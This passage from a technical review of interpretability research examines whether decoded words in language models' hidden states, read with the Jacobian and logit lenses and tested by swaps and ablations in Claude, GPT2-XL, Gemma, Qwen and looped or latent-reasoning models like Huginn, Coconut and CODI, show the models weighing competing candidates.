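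Lioubashevski and colleagues also tested their account by intervention. In one text, GPT2-XL predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 for "wanted" and layer 40 for "the". They copied the hidden state after layer 25 at "wanted" into the next layer at "the". In pairs like this, the shared prediction often settled at the layer that received the copy. Copying a state from before the settling layer almost never had this effect. They compare the result to flipping a switch that makes the model start on the next word.

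The definition of settling explains most of this without assuming that the model switches tasks. "Artist" already ranks first in a state from layer 25, but not in one from just before it. Copying the whole state also copies its ranking, so the result doesn't show that the model has finished one task and begun another.

The strongest evidence that runners-up are informative comes from cases where the top word was wrong. In those cases, the second word was the correct next word 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. This difference could arise without the model comparing the two words. Some texts may leave few plausible next words, so that the ranking settles early and the second guess is more often right.

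A runner-up can also score highly just because it is related to the winner. Related words have overlapping directions, so a hidden state that contains only "toy" may also give "ball" a high score. To show that "ball" was a candidate, researchers would have to remove from the hidden state the part of the "ball" direction that isn't shared with "toy", and find that the choice changed. Lioubashevski and colleagues replaced entire hidden states, so they couldn't test individual words this way.

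### Words that come in groups

The J-lens often shows a whole group of related words at once. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of words, and after "shark" alone, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in the range they examined. When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after Claude had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. A long list of related words may therefore represent one category rather than rival answers, since Claude was not choosing between "shark" and "submarine".

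Unrelated concepts can share a hidden state, at least for a simple task. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied a sentence about something else, and words for both appeared at the same token. When one concept was in the top ten, the other was too 46% of the time. The figure was 53% in a control that measured each concept in a separate prompt, so the two seemed not to affect each other. When Claude had to concentrate on one concept and work out 3² − 2, the concept and the result shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. An answer the model is computing thus tends to appear alone. The model did not have to choose between the two items in either experiment.

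The silent line-counting task, in which "forty" appeared among other numbers, looks more like the list of sea words than a contest between candidates. The numbers 39 and 41 are close to 40 in value, while "fifty" and "thirty" resemble "forty" as words for multiples of ten. One rough estimate of the length could produce the nearby numbers, just as one estimate of how many legs an animal has could put both "6" and "8" in a readout. The estimates were rough. In Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number matched the true length between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on how the prompt described the task.

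Claude uses these numbers when it has to report a length. For one line it answered "46", and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, it answered "65". But because they moved all ten numbers together, the result doesn't show whether 45 or 47 separately influenced the answer. If removing what is specific to 47 left the support for 46 unchanged, 47 would be in the readout because it is close to 46, not because it was a candidate.

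### Repeat or switch

In the repeat-or-switch experiment, the candidates are in the prompt, so researchers don't have to infer them as they do with numbers and rhymes. Claude read that its last choice was A and that the outcome had made it happy or sad, and then had to answer A or B. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strategies of repeating and switching in the hidden states, Claude gave the opposite answer.

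At the period that ended the prompt, only the strategy that fit the outcome was strong in the readout. Both versions of the prompt named both strategies, so this can't merely be a repetition of the prompt's words. The output was a letter, so the strategy wasn't the upcoming output either. The strategy is therefore an intermediate step between the reported outcome and the letter.

But a model that followed the rule "if happy, repeat" would give the same readouts and reversals without needing to represent the strategy it didn't follow.

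The losing strategy might have been active earlier. The reported readout comes from one position and takes the median over layers from 38% to 79% of the model's depth, so it could have missed a brief contest in a few layers. The model could also have chosen a strategy at the word "happy" or "sad", before the final period. Reading each layer separately at every position after the outcome would help reveal such a contest. Even then, one happy and one sad version can't show whether the model gives stronger evidence more weight.

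### How to test for competing candidates

The table applies the four tests to each case.

| Case | Survives another lens or a baseline | Edit changes the output as predicted | Rivals coexist | Choice depends on the support for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes in Claude | Partly | Yes | Possibly: two rhymes active | Not tested |
| Blended countries | Yes | Not tested | Not shown | Partly: support varied only in opposite directions |
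| Runners-up in GPT2-XL | Partly | Not tested for single words | Not shown | Not tested |
| Numbers near 40 | Not tested for the neighbours | Only for the numbers as a group | Not shown | Not tested |
| Repeat or switch | Beats a baseline | Yes | Only one strong in the readout | Partly: two outcomes |

The main obstacle is the coexistence test, which requires two rival candidates in one hidden state, each with a separate effect on the choice. None of these experiments shows this. Without such a result, a change in the evidence can show that the model responds to its input, but not that it compared two candidates.

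The repeat-or-switch prompt would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Instead of a happy or sad outcome, the prompt could give each option a record of successes, such as 6 out of 10 for A and 5 out of 10 for B. If the model's last choice was A, "repeat" then means A and "switch" means B. The experiment would have three parts:

1. Find a layer and position where both "repeat" and "switch" are more active than a control word that the prompt also mentions, such as "pause". Weakening "repeat" should make B more likely, and weakening "switch" should make A more likely.
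2. Improve only A's record, for example from 6 successes to 9. This should strengthen "repeat", leave "switch" about the same and make the model choose A more often.
3. Show the model the better record but hold "repeat" at its old strength in all later layers and positions. If the model chooses A less often again, the evidence affected the choice through that representation.

Suppose the better record raises the probability of A from 55% to 85%, but only to 61% when "repeat" is held at its old strength. Then 24 of the 30 percentage points, or 80% of the effect, depended on the change in "repeat". This result would be easier to interpret than the result of editing "rabbit" or "Paris", because the model answers with a letter, so weakening the word "switch" doesn't directly stop it from writing "B".

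Researchers would also need to improve B's record while leaving A's unchanged. If this strengthened "switch" without weakening "repeat", and the model chose B more often, the model would represent the support for each candidate separately and its choice would depend on both. If "repeat" weakened whenever "switch" grew stronger, the hidden state might contain only the difference between the two records, and a threshold on that one number could explain the choice.

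## Decoded words that are present but unused

A model may use a decoded word for one task but not for another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that test this by keeping the text the same and changing only the task.

### One passage, four kinds of task

In the first experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. They gave Claude four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switches languages partway through. They then swapped the J-lens direction of the passage's language for that of another language at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish for French had these effects:

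| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Name the currency before the euro | "Peseta" | "Franc" |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language switches (with a French sentence inserted) | "Yes" | "Yes" |

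"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task, so we can't tell from its presence whether the answer depends on it. Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task changed with the swap on essentially every trial, while the answers to the other two hardly changed. The question about switching is a good test because the inserted sentence was in French. If Claude had compared that sentence with the language named at the edited tokens, the two would have matched and the answer should have become "No".

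A model could behave this way if it represented the passage's language twice. Suppose it uses one coordinate of the hidden state to choose words and another to answer questions about the language, and each coordinate is 1 for Spanish and −1 for French. A Spanish passage gives (1, 1). If the lens decodes only the second coordinate, the swap produces (1, −1), and the model calls the passage French but continues it in Spanish. If both tasks used the same coordinate, the swap would change both the answer and the continuation.

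However, the swap left the hidden states of the passage unchanged, and later positions can attend to those directly. The continuation doesn't depend on "Spanish" at the question's tokens, but it might still depend on the word at other positions. A passage full of Spanish words may also favour a Spanish continuation so strongly that an edit of this size can't overcome it. Swapping at every position and gradually increasing the strength would test both possibilities.

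### A line width missing from the readout

The second experiment used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal width. Claude had to continue the passage with line breaks in the right places, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap from the forties to the sixties in all three tasks. For one passage, they found:

| Task | Numbers in the readout | Before the swap | After the swap |
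|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks at about the right column | No change |
| State the length | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

Claude needs some estimate of line length to break lines in the right place, so it must be using information that the readout doesn't show. If the estimate only helps to time a line break, it would make a line break more likely rather than the word "46", which may be one reason the J-lens doesn't label it with a number.

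Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give a more general reason. They show that the J-lens favours directions along which small changes grow through the layers and have consistent effects. The lens can therefore miss information that the model uses only in a narrow setting or uses differently in different contexts.

The unchanged line breaks add little to this evidence because the readout contained no numbers, so there was almost nothing to swap. The unchanged Spanish continuation is more informative because "Spanish" was in the readout and the same swap worked on other tasks.

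In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache interpret the line-width result as the same information passing from automatic use to a form the model can report. But Claude might count the characters separately when asked for the length. Researchers could test this by changing the estimate that controls the line breaks and checking whether the reported number changes too.

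Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern with grammar. When a passage called for an adjective next, Claude wrote "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Claude also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but words for the dialect appeared at few or no positions unless the researchers asked about it.

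A decoded word can also describe something that isn't in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became much stronger in the readout. They also trained a probe to recognise real Python code from the part of the hidden state outside the strongest J-lens directions. This probe responded to real Python code but hardly at all to the instruction. They found the same difference for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. "Python" in a readout therefore doesn't show that the model has mistaken the code for Python.

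### One edit for many questions

A decoded word that the model does use can serve several tasks. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in prompts asking for the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit produced the correct answer for China each time, so the later layers seem to use one representation of the country for different questions.

This example comes from the test with countries, months, animals and number words, where swaps worked best for items that were strongly present before the edit. Countries were the most strongly present and number words the least.

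A failed swap is good evidence that a word is unused only if the word was strongly present before the swap. Even then, the model may be using the same information in another form.

### Fourteen tasks without the strongest decoded words

Swaps test one word at a time. Ablating the ten most active J-lens directions had nearly eliminated correct answers to two-hop questions. To find out which tasks need J-lens directions in general, Gurnee and colleagues ran the same ablation on 14 tasks. They used three strengths, each covering a wider range of layers, and compared the results with those of a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, without ablation.

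| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at the greatest strength | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Scores well below Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same math word problems. Claude answered directly in one and wrote out its reasoning first in the other, where the ablation did much less damage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the hidden states. For example, when calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model that has written "21" can attend to that token and only has to double it next. But each written step is also easier than the whole problem, and any kind of damage may reduce accuracy less on easier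 problems.

On ordinary text, the ablation changed most next-word predictions much less than it changed answers to two-hop questions. The predictions it disrupted often depended on something the text implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its predictions became more generic.

The format of the tasks may explain part of the pattern. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the answer is in the prompt or is one of a few options. In most of the tasks where performance collapsed, the model has to produce the answer itself. Multiple-choice questions and trivia both require factual knowledge, yet performance fell only on trivia. Summaries and sonnets are also long, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options would show how much the format matters.

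### Does a swap only make a word easier to say?

J-lens directions are good at making a model say a word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that in 18 of 19 open models, adding a word's J-lens direction halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words tested. In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda raises this effect as an alternative explanation for some of Anthropic's experiments, since an edit may simply make the model more or less likely to write a particular word.

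The objection weakens the result in which Claude called the Spanish passage "French", because the swap strengthened the direction for that very word. It also explains why the continuation stayed in Spanish, since the word "French" rarely comes up in a story.

A push toward the swapped-in word doesn't explain the other answers. A push toward "French" should produce "French", not "Victor Hugo" or "Bonjour", and a push toward "China" should not produce the name of its capital. The first-letter question is an especially good control because Claude never outputs a number. After the swap, Claude answered "S", which is correct for any number in the sixties, so it must have used the new number to work out the letter.

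Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues had an effect opposite to the one the objection predicts. They wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France. Claude then had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers ablated the direction for the implied word at two depths and measured how likely Claude was to say that word on 63 items:

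| Layers ablated (% of depth) | Asked to name the implied item | Asked to name a different one |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | Almost no change | About five times as likely to say it by mistake |
| 75–92 | Less likely to say it | Less likely to say it |

Claude seems to need the word "France" at that depth in order to avoid saying it, since the earlier ablation would have reduced mistakes if it had only made the word harder to say. An equally large edit suppressing another item from the same category only slightly increased mistakes. Claude therefore uses the word in these layers for one task but makes little use of it for the other, although both tasks concern France.

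### Does ablation damage unrelated processing?

Removing ten directions at every position could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the decoded words. The ablation didn't remove the words Claude was about to output, so it at least didn't simply block the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a control that removed random directions.

A random control is fair only if it changes the hidden state as much as the real ablation does. Removing ten random directions out of thousands usually changes the state very little. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues matched the size of the control's change to that of the real ablation at each token. They asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness and measured how often it used the language of experience. Ablating the J-lens directions greatly reduced such language, while the matched controls left it near its usual level. General damage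 is therefore an unlikely explanation for that result, but it could still explain the results on the 14 tasks.

An ablation can also miss information that the model uses. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the item a question was about changed only 28% of a Qwen model's answers, while removing an unrelated word's direction changed none. In Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times, removing one direction during the second pass changed none of 42 answers, but removing ten left only 6 correct. The model could apparently rebuild the information after the smaller edit.

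The measured effect of removing a representation also depends on what replaces it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes models that can pass information through a built-in workspace or around it. In one version of the experiment, the researchers set the workspace to zero for half of the training examples. When they set it to zero in testing, two of these models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers. When they replaced its contents with those from another example, the same two models lost 96 and 84. The models had learned to work with an empty workspace, but they still used its contents when it had any.

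Claude didn't have this kind of training, but in the five surviving tasks it might similarly use the decoded words when they are available and manage without them otherwise. Replacing those words with ones from a different prompt, instead of removing them, would be a stricter test.

### When is a task automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't depend on J-lens directions "automatic" and suggest that one could define the term this way for language models. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks don't need those directions.

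The passage experiments avoid much of this problem. They compare tasks that use the same information. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in the brain, predicts which of those tasks the swap should affect. If the swap had changed the Spanish continuation to French, the prediction would have failed. But the researchers chose tasks where the distinction seemed clear, and they acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will depend on J-lens directions.

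The researchers list recalling a single fact among the automatic tasks, yet their ablation greatly lowered scores on trivia questions. Some of those questions may take more than one step, but this explanation needs independent evidence. One could have people classify a new set of tasks as automatic or deliberate before anyone runs the ablation, then check how often the results match their classifications.

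### Mixed results on open models

*JLence*, one developer's reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, supports only part of the account. Swapping France for China changed the models' answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. But with the same edit, Gemma-2-9B also answered "Beijing" when asked for Germany's capital, so the edit apparently moved European countries in general toward China. Qwen2.5-7B's answer about Germany did not change.

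In the Spanish experiment, the models called the passage French after the swap, as Claude did, but they also continued it in French. We would expect this if both tasks used the same representation of the language.

The ablations in *JLence* were no more selective than random ones. In Gemma-2-9B, removing 40 J-lens directions lowered multi-step reasoning scores by 36%, and removing 40 random directions lowered them by 32%. On automatic tasks, removing the J-lens directions lowered scores by 17%, compared with 43% for the random ones.

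The developer attributes these differences from Claude mainly to model size, but the methods also differed. The ablation in Gemma removed the same directions for every input, whereas the one in Claude removed the most active directions at each position. The developer also built the lens for Gemma from only about 128 tokens of text, compared with 128,000 for Claude.

Two studies of larger models give some support to the original findings. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, described in the invited commentary, swapping a word the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. Tests with multilingual prompts and typos also worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic did not. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The replication did not include the passage experiments.

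*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether Gemma-3-27B could keep track of which item fills which role, and compared this with simple recall. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at the item's token reduced the model's preference for the correct role by 28%. Nearly all of this loss was specific to roles, and it was larger than the loss from removing matched random directions. The result held for three versions of the lens. Difficulty alone can't explain why the role tasks were affected more, because the recall tasks were about as hard. Running the four-task Spanish experiment on Gemma-3-27B would help show whether the results in *JLence* come from the smaller models or from the method.

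## Models that loop or reason in hidden states

Nearly all the models discussed so far run each layer once per token, so longer reasoning has to go through the text they write. Some newer models do extra computation between tokens without writing it down. Looped models run the same layers several times, while latent chain-of-thought models feed a hidden state back in as input where an ordinary model would write a token. Readers may be especially tempted to say that these models deliberate, because they have more room to weigh options before they answer.

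### Two ways to compute without writing

Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained on 800 billion tokens. It predicts a token as follows:

1. Two layers, called the prelude, turn the text into a set of vectors e.
2. A core of four layers receives e and a random starting state s_0, and produces a new state s_1.
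3. The core runs again on e and s_1, then on e and s_2, and so on for r loops.
4. Two final layers, called the coda, turn s_r into probabilities for the next token.

The model has only eight layers, but with 32 loops the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose it after training. Geiping and colleagues hope that this kind of reasoning allows "the deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously".

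*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In Coconut, the model uses the last layer's hidden state at one position directly as the input vector at the next position. Each vector it passes on this way is a latent thought. After a fixed number of latent thoughts, the model returns to writing text.

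Hao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on written-out solutions. They then replaced the first step of each solution with latent thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. The training loss covered only the remaining text, so a latent thought didn't have to mean the same as the step it replaced.

*CODI* (2025) uses the same feedback but trains the model in a single stage. One network learns both as a teacher that writes out its reasoning and as a student that uses latent thoughts. The loss is

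L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. L_KD penalises differences between the teacher's and student's hidden states at a key token just before the answer. The student therefore has to reach a similar state but can get there in a different way.

### The claim of a breadth-first search

Hao and colleagues make the strongest claim that such models keep alternatives open. Their ProsQA puzzles consist of statements about invented categories, such as "Every dax is a wug", and ask which of two categories a named individual belongs to. Several chains of statements start from the individual, and many do not reach the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning has to pick one chain at a time, while a breadth-first search follows all of them one step at a time.

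In Hao and colleagues' main example, Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. They gave Coconut one latent thought, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each category coming first. "Lempus" was the most likely, at 33%. After two latent thoughts, the most likely was "rorpus", at 87%, which follows from grimpus, not lempus. Across the test puzzles, the probability was spread over several categories after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. They conclude that the latent thoughts hold several possible next steps and that the model gradually eliminates the wrong ones.

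*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) describes a transformer that could, in principle, hold rival reasoning paths at once and choose between them by where they lead, which would count as deliberation. Suppose that Alex is an A and a B, every A is a C, and every B is a D. The first latent thought could be the sum of the vectors for A and B, and the second the sum of the vectors for C and D. If the question is whether Alex is a D or an E, the model could answer D because the second thought contains D but not E.

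The probabilities from Coconut are weak evidence of such a search. With four categories, a model that couldn't distinguish the right one would give each 25%, so 33% for the leader may just reflect uncertainty. The higher figure after two thoughts can also be explained more simply, since Hao and colleagues found that the model judges categories more accurately near the end of a chain, where there is less left to work out.

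### Removing the latent thoughts

Nearly all of Coconut's improvement on ProsQA came from its staged training rather than its latent thoughts, which weakens the case that the search takes place in those thoughts. When Hao and colleagues used the same staged training without latent thoughts, accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 97.0% for Coconut and 76.7% for training only on questions and answers. Latent thoughts made more difference on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where accuracy was 34.1% with them and 21.6% without.

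Those figures compare separately trained models. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) instead removed the latent thoughts from four already trained Coconut models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. They also decoded the latent thoughts of the GPT-2 version and found that the final answer ranked highest from the start. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest until the last step. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it from thought to thought.

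In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) reached a similar result by ending the latent phase early. Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any latent thoughts on ProsQA or on a related set of logic puzzles. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it to reach the same answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer either directly or after latent thoughts. On the logic puzzles, Coconut scored the same both ways, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points.

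These results contradict the claim that Coconut solves the puzzles by searching in its latent thoughts. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the model might still search in some way while it reads the question. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also describes a collapse of Coconut's reasoning pattern. A modified version of Coconut that counters this collapse raised GPT-2's accuracy on a set of math problems from 34.09% to 41.06%, so the collapse may be a flaw in the training method rather than a limit of latent thoughts in general.

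### Soft thinking

Soft thinking needs no training. Instead of picking one token as the next input, the model uses the average of all the tokens' starting vectors, weighted by probability:

e_soft = sum over all tokens of p(token) × e(token)

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) says that this preserves alternatives from the next-token distribution. The input contains these alternatives, but the model might still use only the most likely token.

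In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Averaged over eight benchmarks, soft thinking scored two to six points lower than ordinary sampling. At nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning, they then compared the model's predictions when its input was the blend, the blend's top token alone or its second token alone. The blend nearly always led to the same prediction as the top token, while the second token often led to a completely different one.

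This is unsurprising at most steps, because the blend is almost entirely one token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the weights in the same model and found an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as for a split of 96% to 4%. When the model's predictions were uncertain, the competing tokens were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks. So even a model that preserved the whole blend would rarely hold two rival answers.

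Wu and colleagues also tried a more balanced blend, with weights of 60% and 40%, at points where the top two tokens led to different continuations. In the first two or three layers, the logit lens increasingly showed words from both continuations. In later layers, words from the first token's continuation dominated and the second's faded, though not completely, because the two continuations share some words.

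Wu and colleagues describe this as the model initially considering both paths. But both were present because the researchers put them in the input, as with the blended country names in Claude. The first token also always had the larger weight, so a simple threshold could explain why it won. The evidence of a choice would be stronger if earlier text favouring the second token could make it win despite its smaller weight.

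Training on next-token prediction may cause this narrowing. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal blends of random tokens, and its readouts narrowed to a few tokens in the last layers. The same network's readouts stayed spread out when its weights were random. The narrowing developed gradually during training.

### Which intermediate values CODI computes

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task in which every intermediate value is known. The model receives numbers x_1, x_2 and so on. The first state s_1 is x_1, and each later state is

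s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

so the result is the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 9 and 3, the intermediate value is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The next result is 37 × 3 + 1 = 112, which leaves a remainder of 12, the answer.

On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens decoded the intermediate value at all six latent thoughts, with an average probability of 36% to 71%. Liang and Pan then changed x_2, which made the answer wrong, and copied in hidden states from the original run. Copying the state at the marker that opens the latent phase restored every answer. Copying the first latent thought restored about 80%, copying the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers, and copying any later thought restored none.

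The third and fourth thoughts can still supply the value. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one of the latent thoughts, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Patching the third or fourth probably failed because the answer position could still read the wrong value from the earlier ones. The fifth and sixth thoughts failed both tests, so the value seems to be encoded there but unused.

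With three steps, both intermediate values could be decoded. With four to 31 steps, only the last one or two could. The model seems to skip the early values, which often have little effect on the answer. For example, if x_t is 10, the next state has only five possible values, because multiplying by 10 leaves a remainder of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Most of the earlier history then no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge states in this way, so a model can often get the right answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

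When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no multiplier merged states. Accuracy fell sharply, and they could no longer decode even the last intermediate value. The model had largely failed to learn the task, so the failed decoding isn't evidence that it computed the values in an unreadable form.

Word problems give similar results. In one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, someone solves three crosswords that take 10 minutes each and eight sudokus that take 5 minutes each. Coconut's latent thoughts decoded to 30, then 40, then 70, with non-numeric tokens between them. Across four models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the readouts for 65% to 93% of correct answers when they let each step use numbers from the question as inputs. Solutions to other problems of the same length appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, even counting the best of five.

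For 24% to 36% of wrong answers, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found a correct solution in the readouts, but an incorrect one appeared more strongly. This could mean that the model represented two competing solutions. But the tokens for each were spread over several latent thoughts, and nobody removed one solution to test whether the model would give the other as its answer. They call their evidence correlational.

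### Decoding Huginn loop by loop

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn. They gave the model arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7, and told it to answer immediately. It got 19% of 2,000 problems right. From these correct cases, they chose 67 in which the intermediate result and the answer were both single digits, and tracked the two digits over 16 loops.

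If Huginn computed the intermediate result first, that result's rank should improve before the final answer's. Instead, the ranks of both digits improved quickly in the early loops, with the final digit ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate digit overtook it in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer then, but they didn't test this. Logit-lens readouts from the other core layers gave no clear sign of separate steps either.

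More loops didn't replace written reasoning either. On GSM8K without written steps, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and more loops brought no further gain. With written steps and 64 loops, accuracy was 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under more lenient scoring.

Lu and colleagues found that the readouts depended heavily on the decoder. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs a hidden state through Huginn's own final two layers before decoding it. In one example, they decoded the same state after the last core layer with both:

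| Lens | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" |
| Coda lens | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

After the first core layer, by contrast, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". A researcher who used only the logit lens might conclude that the last core layer's output no longer represented the sum, although the next loop works on that output.

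Latent thoughts cause the same problem. A tuned lens trained on a CODI model's latent thoughts doesn't work on hidden states from outside the latent phase. Two versions of the lens, one trained only on the fifth latent thought and one on the first and fifth, also show "Therefore" at the first and third latent thoughts, but the other versions don't.

### The Jacobian lens on looped models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares Huginn with Ouro, which runs all of its 48 layers four times, and with an ordinary Qwen model. On two-hop questions, swapping the unstated middle term had very different effects:

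| Model | Parameters | Layers | Correct before the swap | New answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 64, run once | 63% | 52% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48, run four times | 48% | 29% |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 core layers, run 16 times | 28% | 6% |

Huginn's figure is low partly because the model has difficulty with the questions themselves. The designs also differ in where an edit can work. In a related test with facts about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps in Ouro succeeded 38% of the time when the researchers repeated them in every loop from the second on, but 21% when they edited only the second. When edits to the second loop alone failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that loop and 44th at the end of the last one, while the original answer returned to first place.

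The later loops may have recomputed the original answer from the prompt, which the edit hadn't changed. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Ouro considered the new answer and rejected it.

Huginn also recomputes its answers. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third loop to the last. But when the researchers replaced the vectors e with those of another prompt partway through, the model always gave the other prompt's answer, even when the change came as late as the 12th loop. The repeated readouts of "Tokyo" are therefore not evidence that the model stored an early decision and kept checking it.

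The J-lens needed changes before it worked on these models. A lens fitted to Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops. Separate lenses for the end of each loop showed "Italy" from the second loop on when the model was asked about the currency of the boot-shaped country. In Huginn, a lens worked only for the one or two loops before the state it was fitted to predict. Concepts seemed to accumulate as the model ran when only some loops had lenses, but their number stayed roughly level through the middle loops when every loop had one.

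One example comes closer to showing two competing answers, but doesn't establish it. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". "Euro" appeared 259 times in the readouts of the second loop and 188 times in the last, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390. But "Italy" is a step toward the answer, and the alternative to "euro" is "lira". The counts also combine many layers and positions, so they don't show two candidates in one hidden state. "Euro" might appear only because the question mentions a currency and the year 2002. Removing it in the second loop would show whether it affected the answer.

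Failing to find an alternative with the J-lens would also be weak evidence that the model had none. The J-lens finds content by its effect on the output, so it could miss an alternative that the model represented but wasn't currently using.

### Readable states that no longer work

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) combined readouts with interventions on small looped models, each with three shared layers and hidden states of 256 numbers. The models had to follow a chain of relations from one item to the next, like finding the home city of a friend's employer. Training used sequences of up to 12 tokens and rewarded only the final answer.

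One looped model adds the input again in every loop. The logit lens, applied at the position where the model gives its answer, decoded each intermediate item in the right order, even for sequences of 15 tokens. When Liang and colleagues copied in the state from another example, the model applied the next relation from the original example to the item from the other one. This is strong evidence that the model computes the chain step by step.

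The other design receives the input only once and stores each item at the position of the relation that leads to it. An item could remain readable there after it had stopped being useful. Liang and colleagues took the state for one item either fresh or after further loops, and inserted it at a later point in the chain:

| Inserted state | Score for the correct next item |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.650 |
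| After further loops | 0.038 |
| After further loops, with a "freshness" direction added | 0.698 |
| Fresh, with the same direction removed | 0.031 |

The older state still decoded to the right item 96.9% of the time. Someone relying on the readout would therefore think the item was available for the next step, when the model could hardly use it. The direction that determined whether the model could use the item doesn't correspond to another item, so a list of decoded items wouldn't reveal it.

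The models also didn't need all the intermediate steps to answer correctly. On the arithmetic task with remainders after division by 50, models of both designs could solve longer problems than those they were trained on, although most of the early values were hard to decode.

### Rivals in models trained to search

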